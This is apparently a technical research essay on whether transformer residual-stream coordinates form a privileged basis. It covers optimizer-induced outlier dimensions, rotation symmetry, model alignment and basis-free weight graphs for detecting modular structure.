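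This comparison is only fair if the models are equally well trained, because a poor model might not have developed outliers yet. Gradient descent is slow on transformers, so Kaul and colleagues ran it for eight times as many steps as Adam. With momentum, it reached a perplexity of 25.3, slightly better than Adam's 26.6, so its low kurtosis can't be the result of poor training. Without momentum, the perplexity was 33.4, which makes that run weaker evidence.

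A kurtosis of 5.0 is still too high for a basis with no special role. In a stream several hundred coordinates wide, the kurtosis of a random direction varies by only about 0.2 around 3. That run probably still depended slightly on the axes, but far less than with Adam.

Kaul and colleagues then built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in random axes. It draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each set of weights and keeps it fixed. At each step it multiplies the gradient g by Q, applies Adam to Qg, and multiplies the resulting update by Qᵀ to return to the stored coordinates. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 and the perplexity stayed about the same.

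This comparison changes the attention mechanism as well as the optimizer. Ordinary softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. It often attends to the first token, the only one visible from every position. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's weights can all be close to zero. The kurtosis of 1,657 is for the first token only, where outliers are most extreme. For later tokens, the kurtosis of the same model fell from 352 to 3.0. The smaller models make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

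| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2, 130M | modified | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2, 130M | ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 |
| GPT-2, 130M | modified | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2, 130M | ordinary | Adam | 17.4 | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2, 130M | modified | Adam | 17.2 | 208 | 181 |
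| Llama 2, 130M | ordinary | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2, 130M | modified | OrthoAdam | 17.3 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the modified softmax reduces the kurtosis of the first token but not of later ones, while OrthoAdam mainly affects later tokens. In Llama 2, OrthoAdam alone has almost no effect, with all measurements within about 2% of those for ordinary Adam. This is surprising because OrthoAdam makes a large difference when combined with the modified softmax.

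In a model with full rotation symmetry, OrthoAdam as published should favor no axes, whichever softmax the model uses. Rotating the stream has the same effect on OrthoAdam as drawing different matrices Q, and all choices of Q are equally likely. A huge first-token vector could still appear, but it should point in a random direction and have a kurtosis near 3. The reported kurtosis values of 446 and 436 mean that something else in those runs distinguished the axes. Dropout on the stream, rounding, or rotations less random than the algorithm specifies could each have done this.

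Kaul and colleagues found that the normalization's separate gains are a source of axis dependence. When they restored these gains, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam and the modified softmax rose from 3.0 to 381 with RMSNorm and to 188 with LayerNorm. Folding the gains into the read matrices makes a finished model fully rotatable, but during training each gain is a parameter that stretches the stream along one stored axis. A rotated model would need gains along the rotated axes, but its gains still act along the stored ones. With these gains, even gradient descent is not equivariant to rotations of the stream.

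This fits with Anthropic's result that removing the gains didn't remove the outliers in a model trained with Adam. Gains therefore aren't necessary for outliers, but the OrthoAdam runs suggest they can be sufficient. Since many published language models have separate gains, switching only the optimizer might not make their stored axes arbitrary.

### Whether residual connections could be the cause

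Another possible explanation is that residual connections amplify heavy tails by themselves. If one coordinate is slightly larger than the others, it makes up more of each layer's input. The layers may then write more to it, and the skip connection carries the sum forward, so the imbalance could grow with depth.

But with full rotation symmetry and an equivariant optimizer, the same process would amplify any direction equally well, so the direction that grew largest would be random relative to the stored axes. Even if that direction made up almost all of the stream, the stream's kurtosis would still be about 3. Outlier coordinates appear only if something turns the large direction towards an axis, and residual connections can't do this.

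The experiments are consistent with this. Kurtosis was close to 3 in Anthropic's independent-rotations model and in the two largest models that Kaul and colleagues trained with both changes, all of which kept their residual connections. In the smaller models with both changes, it was between about 4 and 10, still far below the values with Adam and ordinary softmax. In the GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, the largest first-token value still averaged 388, but kurtosis was 3.1. The first-token vector was very long but not aligned with any axis.

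Residual connections might still affect another kind of non-Gaussianity, heavy tails across tokens in the values along a single direction. These can arise, for instance, if a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. They can occur along directions in any basis, so they give no reason to use the stored coordinates as nodes in a weight graph.

### Why some rotations slow Adam down

Anthropic's finding that rotating the residual stream does no harm seems to conflict with other experiments. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam in a randomly rotated parameter space. They rotated the gradients, computed Adam's step from them, and rotated the step back. GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly, and a small vision transformer 96% more slowly. Gradient descent was unaffected, as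 expected.

The explanation lies in which weights a rotation mixes. For practical reasons, Maes and colleagues split the parameters into random groups of 768 and rotated each group. One group could contain weights from an embedding, an attention head and an MLP in different layers. Rotating GPT-2's residual stream also mixes weights in groups of 768, but each group is a single vector, such as one neuron's read vector or one token's embedding.

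Maes and colleagues also tried narrower rotations, and several of them correspond closely to parts of a stream rotation.

| Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on GPT-2's training | Part of a stream rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| those into the same neuron | none, or slightly faster | yes, for read matrices |
| those of the same token in the embedding | not noticeable | yes |
| those out of the same input | some slowdown | yes, for write matrices |
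| all those in the same layer | larger slowdown | no |
| any in the model | 16% slowdown | no |

Most of the harmful rotations never occur in a stream rotation. Even the third row overstates the risk, because Maes and colleagues applied that rotation to all the matrices at once, including read matrices, where it mixes weights from different neurons. A stream rotation keeps those weights separate.

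When Maes and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, rotating the embeddings hurt training most. They suspect this is because of word frequency. A common token has large gradients at nearly every step and a rare one has almost none, and Adam compensates by giving each weight its own scale. Mixing the weights of common and rare tokens destroys this advantage, but mixing weights within one token's vector preserves it because those weights all share that token's frequency.

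The attention value matrices were a partial exception. Rotating them did noticeable harm, and restricting the rotation to weights that feed the same channel didn't help. Rotating the residual stream also rotates the value matrices in this restricted way, so it may do slight harm. If so, the effect was too small to distinguish from the noise in Anthropic's loss curves.

No one has yet fully explained what makes a basis good for Adam. Xie and colleagues proposed measuring it by the sum of the absolute values of all the loss's second derivatives, where lower is better. Maes and colleagues found that this sum rose under global rotations, which also slowed training. But it also rose when the rotations mixed only weights into the same neuron, which did not harm training.

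These studies measure how fast Adam trains, which is a separate question from whether its axes acquire meaning. With the within-neuron rotations, for example, Adam trained equally well in many different bases for each read vector, but each basis can lead to a different model.

### Muon, Shampoo and the embeddings

Optimizers that treat a weight matrix as a whole can keep much of Adam's adaptivity without its preferred axes. Muon's update is UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix. If the momentum of a write matrix is multiplied on the left by a rotation R, U becomes RU, so the update is also multiplied by R. The same holds for read matrices, where the rotation multiplies on the right. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, and Singh shows that this approximation is also exactly equivariant.

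Shampoo multiplies the gradient on each side by a matrix computed from past gradients. If the coordinates are rotated, these matrices rotate with them, and so does the update. Some versions of Shampoo take their step sizes from an entrywise Adam calculation, which makes their updates depend on the choice of axes.

Adam can become equivariant if it works in a basis computed from the gradients. Maes and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ of each layer's gradient at regular intervals and ran Adam in the resulting axes. GPT-2 trained faster this way than in the standard basis. In these axes, Adam squares the entries of UᵀGV. If a rotation R turns G into RG, it also turns U into RU, so these entries stay the same. The procedure is therefore equivariant, apart from the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors. The same reasoning applies to ARO, Gong and colleagues' optimizer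 that works in rotated coordinates, if its rotation turns with the gradients.

An equivariant update rule for the weight matrices doesn't make the whole training process equivariant. Muon users commonly train the embeddings and the output layer with Adam, as Singh did. This didn't affect the twin experiment, because rotating a head's queries and keys doesn't change the embeddings or the output layer, but it could affect an experiment that rotates the residual stream, which rotates both.

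On its first step, Adam moves a token's embedding by the same amount, up or down, along each stored axis where the gradient is clearly nonzero. The embeddings supply the stream's initial value, so this dependence on the axes reaches every layer, including those trained with Muon. A Muon-trained transformer may therefore still have a privileged basis, though Singh's experiments don't address how strong it would be. Anthropic's results give some reason to expect a weak effect, since large outliers appeared only when many layers shared the same axes. However, the embedding is the one part that every later layer reads, which could make the effect stronger.

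Adam's update rule would be equivariant to rotations if it averaged the squared gradients over each token's vector and used one denominator per token, because rotations preserve the length of each gradient vector. Any separate normalization gains would also have to be removed. Rare tokens would still get larger relative steps than they do under gradient descent. The finding that rotations within a token's embedding do no noticeable harm suggests that this small change to Adam would do little harm either.

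### What outlier dimensions imply for modules

Outliers show that training with Adam can make a few stream coordinates very different from random directions, but not that the other coordinates are special. In Anthropic's model, even 60 outlier dimensions would be less than 5% of the stream. High kurtosis doesn't show that the other coordinates are special either, since a single huge coordinate is enough to raise it.

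An outlier also doesn't have to represent anything about the text. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are outliers on every input, and they suspect the outliers are artifacts of the optimizer. Their models without outliers predicted text just as well. Transformers evidently don't need such coordinates, although a particular trained model may rely on them.

Why Adam produces a few huge coordinates is also unclear. Adam is not rotation-equivariant, so it can produce outliers aligned with the axes, but its first step changes all the weights in a vector by about the same amount, which does not single out any coordinate. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models were attached to the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have kept moving those weights further than the rest. A full explanation would have to cover what starts this process and why it stops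 at a small number of coordinates. Without one, we have no theoretical reason to think that Adam also sorts the ordinary coordinates into groups, and de Varda and colleagues found in their activation study that the ordinary coordinates align with features only slightly better than random directions do.

Large weights turn outliers into hubs in a weight graph, and these hubs can hide real modules. The four-wire model from earlier has a two-group division with an n-cut of 0. If we add a fifth coordinate that holds the same value on every token, and all four readers read it with weight 3, each reader receives a constant as well as its own signal. The constant acts as a bias, so the four wires remain independent. But if the new coordinate joins the first group, edges of total strength 6 connect it to the second group. The group volumes are then 26 and 14, and the n-cut rises to 6/26 + 6/14, or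 about 0.66. Leaving the fifth coordinate out of the graph, as Filan and colleagues do with ordinary biases, returns the n-cut to 0.

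## What the embedding and unembedding matrices fix

Adam can make a few stream coordinates unusual without giving them any meaning. The embedding and unembedding matrices are a more promising source of meaningful directions, because each of their rows belongs to a known token. Rotating the residual stream changes the entries in the row for "Paris" but not the token it belongs to.

### When token vectors rule out a rotation

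Rotating the residual stream by R normally replaces each token's embedding vector e with Re. If we hold the embedding table fixed instead, the only rotations left are those with Re = e for every token. If the token vectors span the stream, every stream vector is a weighted sum of them, so R leaves every vector unchanged and must be the identity. The same argument works for the rows of a fixed unembedding matrix.

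If the fixed vectors span only k of the d dimensions, any rotation within the other d − k dimensions remains possible. In a two-dimensional stream with the single token vector (1, 0), one can still flip the sign of the second coordinate. A second token with the vector (1, 1) rules this out.

Ordinary training updates both matrices, so both rotate with the other weights. The task determines which row belongs to "Paris" but not the numbers in that row. We can solve for the rotation between two rotated copies of a model from their embedding tables, provided the token vectors span the residual stream. But the tables give no reason to prefer one copy's axes to the other's.

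Freezing the embeddings would not make the axes meaningful either. If we freeze them at random Gaussian vectors, the identity is the only rotation that leaves the embedding table unchanged. But the distribution we drew the vectors from has no preferred direction, so coordinate 17 still has no special connection to any token.

Tying the two matrices also preserves the rotation symmetry, but it prevents the model from using different bases at its two ends. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Mark Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through models with tied matrices. In an untied model with folded gains, the embedding and earlier layers could absorb this rotation by using a basis rotated the opposite way. A tied matrix would have to be in both bases at once, which is why Oskin describes the tied unembedding as a privileged object. However, it constrains only rotations that start partway through the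 model.

### Reference directions without axes

GPT-2 small has 50,257 token vectors in a 768-dimensional stream. At most 768 nonzero vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so no rotation can give most tokens an axis of their own.

Token vectors can fix a rotation without determining a choice of axes. Suppose three tokens in a plane have the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. They span the plane, so the only rotation that leaves all three unchanged is the identity. But there is no reason to run an axis along one of them rather than another, and no two are perpendicular.

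We can compute perpendicular axes from a token table, for example the directions in which its vectors vary most. These axes rotate with the model, so a cluster score computed in them would be the same for every rotated copy. In the three-token example, the table varies equally in all directions, so this method doesn't single out any axes. In a real table the axes would be well defined, but they would change if we weighted tokens by frequency instead of equally. They also have no clear connection to groups of neurons that work together.

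### Aligning two models

Researchers can compare two separately trained models by giving them the same text and looking for a rotation that turns one model's stream vectors into the other's. Let A and B contain these vectors as rows, with each model's mean vector subtracted. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes

‖AO − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(OᵀAᵀB)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on O. If AᵀB has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the trace is largest at O = UVᵀ, where it equals the sum of the singular values. Han derives this solution while proving that the raw distance between two models' features depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

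The method returns a rotation even for unrelated models, so one has to check how well the rotation fits. It is also unreliable in directions along which the stream vectors hardly vary, because the data barely constrain where the rotation should send those directions.

### Models that share their embeddings

Jordan McCann's preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* uses Procrustes alignment and compares models with and without shared embeddings. The smaller models have two layers, 104,448 parameters and a residual stream of width 64. They read strings of three kinds of brackets and predict the current token, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid.

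McCann trained one of these models normally, then trained four more with its final embedding and output matrices, which stayed frozen. Another five models shared no trained weights, and neither did the nine Pythia-70m models that McCann also compared.

For each comparison, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to another. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild stream vectors from a few active features. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation that the rebuilt vectors reproduce. It is negative when the rebuilt vectors are less accurate than always guessing the mean. The table omits the bracket models with shared matrices at the input, where their stream vectors are identical.

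| | Bracket models, shared matrices | Bracket models, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without alignment | negative | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after alignment | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |
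| Trace of the rotation, from its distance | 7 to 20 | 1 to 6 | 0.3 |

The last row follows from ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R. The trace of a random rotation is usually within about 2 of zero, so the rotation's distance from the identity is close to √(2d). If k directions stay fixed and the rest rotate randomly, the trace is about k. The shared matrices therefore seem to fix the equivalent of 7 to 20 of the 64 directions.

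The embedding and unembedding matrices could not have fixed all 64 residual stream dimensions. The bracket strings use only 9 of the 40 vocabulary tokens, and the position encoding adds six dimensions, so the input vectors span at most 15. The output matrices fix more directions, but they only have to distinguish a few tokens, nine depths and whether the string is valid. The position encoding may also explain why the trace reaches 6 in the independent models, since they all use the same fixed formula for it.

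McCann then tested particular directions with steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average stream vectors for two kinds of input, and adding it to the stream pushes the model towards one of them. Among the models with shared matrices, a vector for nesting depth, whose direction is fixed by the shared output matrix for depth, worked about as well in the other models as in the one it came from. A vector for invalid strings, whose direction the shared matrices fix only partly, needed about four times the dose. A vector for closing brackets lay mostly along interior directions. A small dose of it had no effect on the original model but lowered the others' accuracy by 18 percentage points.

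### Are the fitted rotations random?

McCann's case for uniformly random rotations rests mainly on two measurements of the Pythia models. The rotations' average distance from the identity is almost exactly what it would be for random rotations. Their eigenvalues, which lie on a circle in the complex plane, are spread as evenly as those of random rotations.

Neither measurement shows whether the models share axes. Suppose the second model has the same coordinates as the first but in a random order and with random signs. This signed permutation leaves few coordinates in place, so its trace is near zero and its distance from the identity is again about √(2d). Its eigenvalues also spread around the unit circle, because most coordinates move in a few long cycles and a cycle of m coordinates contributes m evenly spaced eigenvalues. The trace and eigenvalues of R are the same in every orthonormal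 basis, so they can't contain information about particular axes.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* also includes a measurement that does depend on the axes. For Pythia, the average distance from the fitted rotation to the nearest permutation is 29.6. If the models had the same coordinates in a different order, with half the signs flipped, the distance would be about 22.6. The larger measured distance rules out a match between most coordinates.

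McCann attributes the drop from 32.0 to 29.6 to chance, but a few coordinates could still match. McCann doesn't give the value for random rotations, which a rough calculation puts at about 29.9, or 29.7 if the search also allowed sign flips. The measured distance is slightly smaller, as it would be if five to ten of the 512 coordinates matched.

Sweeney found a similar pattern in larger models. He fitted several kinds of map between the residual streams of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from different pretraining runs, and tested them on new text. The best signed permutation did worse than predicting the mean, with an R² of −0.72. A general rotation reached 0.15 and an unrestricted linear map 0.47. But a few coordinates kept the same partner and sign across several unrelated text collections. These were 1.0% of the coordinates in this pair of models, and 3.1% and 0.5% in two other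 pairs.

Sweeney also perturbed matched coordinates and compared how the two models' outputs changed. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the smaller Qwen models, the changes had a correlation of 0.185, versus 0.022 for random partners. So these matches reflect something about the computation, though some may be outlier dimensions of the kind Adam produces.

A small experiment by Sweeney suggests more overlap. He trained two 10-million-parameter models from different seeds and averaged their weights in varying proportions, which raised the loss by up to 1.68 above the level expected from the two models. Matching the models' coordinates by signed permutation before averaging reduced this to 0.42. We would expect matching to help much less if the bases were entirely random relative to each other. But these models had trained for only 1,000 steps, and the larger models show far less overlap.

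Some of the apparent randomness also comes from the fitting method. McCann compared one bracket model at 30,000 steps with the same model at 58,000. Even without alignment, the autoencoder explained 90% to 95% of the variance, so the basis had barely changed. Yet the fitted rotation at the input was 10.4 from the identity, almost as far as a random rotation. This is probably because the input vectors span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, so the fit is almost arbitrary in the others.

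### A symmetry or a different solution

The exact symmetry requires the same rotation at every layer, and it applies to weights as well as activations. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point in the model, but the models still differed afterwards. In Pythia, the activity of the same autoencoder feature in two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after alignment. In the bracket models with shared matrices, large differences between the weights remained even after searching over all the known symmetries.

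The high explained variance after alignment is weaker evidence than it appears. In the bracket models, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real stream vectors scored 0.94 to 0.98, so an alignment can score well by matching these statistics without matching individual features. Han likewise restored a damaged model's internal geometry until it almost matched the original, but the model's perplexity stayed at least 100 times too high.

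Two models can compute the same feature without being rotated copies of each other. Suppose the stream has three dimensions. One model writes the feature along the second axis and the other writes it along the third, and later neurons in each model read it from there. If the token vectors use only the first axis, swapping the other two axes turns one model into the other. If the token vectors use all three axes, writing the feature also changes the scores of some tokens, and the affected tokens differ between the two models. Later layers can cancel this effect before the unembedding, so both models can still perform the task well, but no rotation that keeps the token vectors in place turns one into the other.

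Oskin's results fit this second case. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* compares two models the size of GPT-2 small, trained from different seeds with tied embeddings. Oskin aligned them by their read-outs, the directions that the unembedding uses to score tokens, and obtained an R² of 0.81. After this alignment, the two models' concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for measurement noise within a single model. If the models were rotated copies of each other, the rotation that aligned their read-outs would also have aligned their concepts.

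Oskin calls the choice of concept directions a "free gauge", and trained models to adopt a basis drawn at random in advance. But this freedom concerns which solution training finds. In a finished model, rotating the concept directions while keeping the token vectors fixed can change the outputs, unless the token vectors leave those dimensions unused.

### Tokens as graph nodes

Tokens could replace stream coordinates as the nodes of a weight graph. After folding the normalization gains into the weights, one could connect a token to a neuron with strength |w·e|, where e is the token's embedding vector and w is the neuron's read vector. In a rotated copy the product is (Rw)·(Re) = w·e, so the edge doesn't change. The product of a neuron's write vector and a token's unembedding row doesn't change either, so the graph's n-cut is the same in every rotated copy.

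A graph that links every neuron to every token is large and repetitive. For GPT-2 small, the read vectors of the MLP neurons alone would produce about 1.9 billion edges. Each neuron's 50,257 edges depend on only 768 numbers, so tokens with similar vectors have similar edges. Spellings of the same word could form clusters that reflect the vocabulary more than the network. It also makes sense to subtract the average unembedding vector from every row of the unembedding matrix before computing edges, since this shifts every token's score by the same amount and doesn't change the model's predictions.

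In an untied model, each token needs two nodes, one for its embedding and one for its unembedding. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's two vectors in several untied models and found them largely perpendicular. The embedding represents the token the model has just read, while the unembedding represents a token it may predict next. A tied model uses the same vector for both, so a single node would mix the two meanings.

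Token nodes should work best for the first layer's reads, where the token embeddings have just entered the stream, and for the last layers' writes, which go almost directly to the unembedding. They should work worst in the middle layers. Oskin converted each layer's writes into token scores and measured their angle to the model's final scores. For attention writes, the angle was 75 to 96 degrees at every depth. For MLP writes, it stayed near 85 degrees through most of the model and fell to about 55 degrees at the end. On average, the final prediction did not become the top-scoring token for good until layer 9 of 12.

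If the token vectors span the stream, every nonzero write changes some token scores, even at an angle near 90 degrees, but the pattern of changes from such a write bears little resemblance to the final prediction. Oskin's experiments suggest that this separation is useful. Turning the attention values 10 degrees towards the read-out raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When the mixing between text positions was removed, the two rotations did about equal harm. Guda found that the thousands of dimensions only weakly aligned with the next token are still necessary at every step of generation.

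Concept directions also change from layer to layer. Oskin measured a turn of about 29 degrees per layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction before and after the layers in which it forms, across 493 concept-model pairs. The average cosine was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. A fixed token vector that matches a concept at one depth may therefore match it poorly a few layers later.

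Even a neuron with a random write direction would appear to be associated with some tokens. If GPT-2's token vectors were spread evenly, the cosine between that direction and the closest token vector would typically be about 0.15. Comparing the graph with rotated copies of the whole model can't reveal these chance associations, because all the copies have the same edges. A better comparison would rotate every matrix except the embedding and unembedding. This changes the model's outputs but preserves all the angles between neurons' read and write vectors. If the original n-cut is no lower than the n-cuts of these altered models, the token nodes add no evidence of clusters.

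## Weight graphs that do not use residual coordinates

Token nodes suit the two ends of a transformer, but most neurons and heads sit in between and exchange information mainly with one another. A graph can connect these units directly, without nodes for the residual stream. Every component adds its output to the stream, so multiplying a later layer's read matrix by an earlier layer's write matrix gives the direct linear connection between the two layers, however far apart they are. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights.

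### Edges between neurons

Let u be the write vector of an earlier neuron and v the read vector of a later one, after folding in the normalization gains and any mean subtraction. If the earlier neuron has activation a, it adds au to the stream. This changes the later neuron's input by a(v·u), apart from the division by the root mean square. The edge between the two neurons has strength |v·u|. As with token edges, a rotation R leaves this product unchanged, since (Rv)·(Ru) = v·u. Every rotated copy of the model therefore has the same edges and the same n-cut.

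The four-wire model's graph now has eight nodes, four writers and four readers. Each writer has a product of 1 with its own reader and 0 with the other three. Putting two wires in each group cuts no edges, so the n-cut is 0. The version rotated by the Hadamard matrix has the same products, so its n-cut is now also 0.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron still changes its edges. Dividing v·u by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which doesn't depend on scale, but a neuron with a tiny write vector then counts as much as one with a large write vector.

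### Attention heads as single nodes

A direct edge between neurons acts within one text position, so the graph also needs nodes for the attention heads, which connect positions. Each head can be one node. The channels inside it are unsuitable as nodes because the head's symmetries can mix them. Two products of the head's matrices don't change under those symmetries. W_QK = W_QᵀW_K determines how well two positions match, and W_OV = W_O W_V turns what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another.

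Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an earlier head (1) can influence a later head (2), and give each a composition score.

| Kind | What the earlier head affects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | what the later head looks for | ‖W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖) |
| K-composition | which positions match | ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖) |
| V-composition | what the later head copies | ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_OV(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖) |

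Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A rotation R of the stream turns each of these matrices M into RMRᵀ. The products change in the same way, so their norms stay the same. In models with rotary position encoding, W_QK is exact only when a token is compared with itself, so the Q and K scores are approximations.

K-composition makes induction heads possible. These heads continue repeated text. If "green tea" appeared earlier and the text reaches "green" again, an induction head raises the score of "tea". A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before, and the induction head reads this record through its keys to find the right place.

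Changing the order of the matrices in these products can change the composition scores. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of the scores was wrong because their software reordered the factors in a way that preserves the product's trace but not its Frobenius norm. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends the score to any pair of a writer and a reader:

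C = ‖W_read W_write‖ / (‖W_read‖ ‖W_write‖)

For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine. The online post *formalizing composition* argues that a composition measure should not depend on the choice of basis for directions with equal singular values. C meets this condition because C² is a weighted average of squared cosines in which directions with equal singular values get equal weight.

Scores for neuron edges and head edges are not directly comparable. Suppose one head writes evenly to 64 dimensions and another reads evenly from the same 64. C² is 1/64, so C is 0.125, while an equally perfect match between two neurons gives a C of 1. A graph that mixes heads and neurons therefore needs a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations above chance. *The Communication Map* could have used a normalization that gives perfectly matched heads a score of 1, but then a pair that communicates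 equally along every direction of the stream would also score 1, even though it has no selective connection.

The formula also covers the whole embedding matrix as a single writer and the unembedding as a single reader. In GPT-2 small, heads and neurons in every layer read the embedding more strongly than chance. The share of neurons that read it more strongly than chance minus the share that read it less strongly rises from 8 percentage points in the first layer to 88 in the last. A single embedding node would therefore be a hub and raise the n-cut, as an outlier coordinate does. One can leave the node out or split it into separate tokens.

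### How much unrelated directions overlap

Two random directions in a wide stream are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Their squared cosine averages 1/d, and for large d their absolute cosine averages about √(2/(πd)), or about 0.029 when d = 768. The table shows the summed overlaps between one neuron and many unrelated ones, assuming all their vectors have length 1.

| Unrelated neurons | Sum of absolute cosines | Sum of squared cosines |
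|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (one layer of GPT-2 small) | 88 | 4 |
| 33,792 (all 11 other layers) | 973 | 44 |

A perfect connection adds 1 to the neuron's degree whether edges are absolute values or squares. Even with only one other layer in the graph, it makes up about 1% of the degree with absolute values and 20% with squares.

Training can't remove this overlap, because a layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If the 3,072 write vectors are spread evenly, their squared cosines with any read direction add up to exactly 4. A model can reduce the overlap for only some neurons, by having them read along directions that few others write to.

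Suppose that in two layers of 3,072 neurons, each later neuron reads exactly along the write vector of one partner in the earlier layer, and the partners' directions are random. Putting half of the pairs in each group gives an n-cut of 0.99 with absolute strengths and 0.80 with squared strengths. By a rough estimate, the best division of a network with no partners would score about 0.98 with absolute strengths and 0.97 with squared strengths. The pairing is therefore clear with squared strengths, but chance overlaps hide it completely with absolute ones.

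Overlap does less harm when clusters use separate parts of the stream. If one group of neurons reads and writes in one half of the dimensions and the other group in an orthogonal half, every product between the groups is zero, so both kinds of edge give an n-cut of 0 for any number of neurons.

### Thresholds and null models

Deleting weak edges also reduces noise. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers. According to *The Communication Map*, random directions would give about 14 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, but the trained model has 140,927. A threshold of 0.2 therefore removes nearly all the edges that would arise by chance and leaves about eight edges per neuron on average.

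Thresholding the cosines also removes real connections that are spread over many neurons. Suppose a neuron's read vector points along the sum of 100 orthogonal write vectors, each of length 1. Its cosine with each of them is 0.1. Together they account for the whole read vector, yet a threshold of 0.2 would remove all 100 edges. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would restore them, but would also add edges to about 17 of every 3,072 unrelated neurons.

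Comparison with random directions is also a weak test for trained heads. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the possible connections between heads are at least two standard deviations above chance, compared with 2% to 3% before training. *The Communication Map* instead compares each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and keeps those far above the median. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. The procedure finds unusual connections but not every real one. If most connections of some kind matter to the model, they raise the median, so the procedure can miss them.

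A cluster score needs its own null model. As with token nodes, rotated copies of the whole model cannot serve this purpose. Shuffling the entries of the stored matrices, as Filan and colleagues did, would make the score depend on the basis again, since the axes determine which entries get exchanged. A better null model applies a separate random rotation to each read matrix and each write matrix. This preserves the lengths and angles within each matrix but destroys any alignment between layers. Trained models may easily appear more clustered than this null model simply because their components share some directions, so the size of the gap matters as well as its statistical significance.

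### Clusters in trained transformers

*The Communication Map* applied Louvain, a standard community-detection algorithm, to the selected connections between GPT-2 small's heads. It found five communities, which were stable across ten random seeds. Each spans at least eight of the 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, although the graph was built only from the weights.

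Louvain finds communities even in random graphs, so an ablation provides stronger evidence. The test used 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicted the copy than the original. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with average values removed 94.7% of this improvement. Ablating random sets matched for the number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

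A large effect was likely, since the community contains the heads already known to do the copying. The additional loss from the other 25 heads is more interesting. A fairer control would combine the five induction heads with 25 random heads, because a model may depend on more of its heads once the main ones are gone. The paper also tested only one of the five communities, chosen because its function was known, and it describes the neuron-level structure of its map as largely untested.

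How modular a set of attention heads appears can also depend on what an edge measures. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds two graphs of the attention heads in the language model Qwen3-8B, one with composition scores and one with scores for how much information heads preserve. The composition graph looks more globally connected, while the preservation graph has more local clusters.

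Pochinkov and colleagues used another, simpler basis-free method. Within each MLP layer, they grouped neurons with similar read vectors, using a version of k-means that makes equal-sized groups. Rotations preserve distances, so they don't change the grouping if the gains are folded in. In a vision transformer and in Mistral 7B, the groups matched task-specific neurons better in the early and late layers than in the middle. Neurons with similar read vectors respond to similar inputs, but they need not be connected to each other, so these groups are not clusters in the n-cut sense.

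### What a virtual weight leaves out

Virtual weights connect each MLP layer to every later one, which gives 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 small and 4,560 in a model with 96 layers. The 620 million edges between GPT-2 small's neurons come from about 57 million stored weights, so they are far from independent. The clusters may also depend on whether one chooses to count an edge across 11 layers as much as an edge between adjacent layers.

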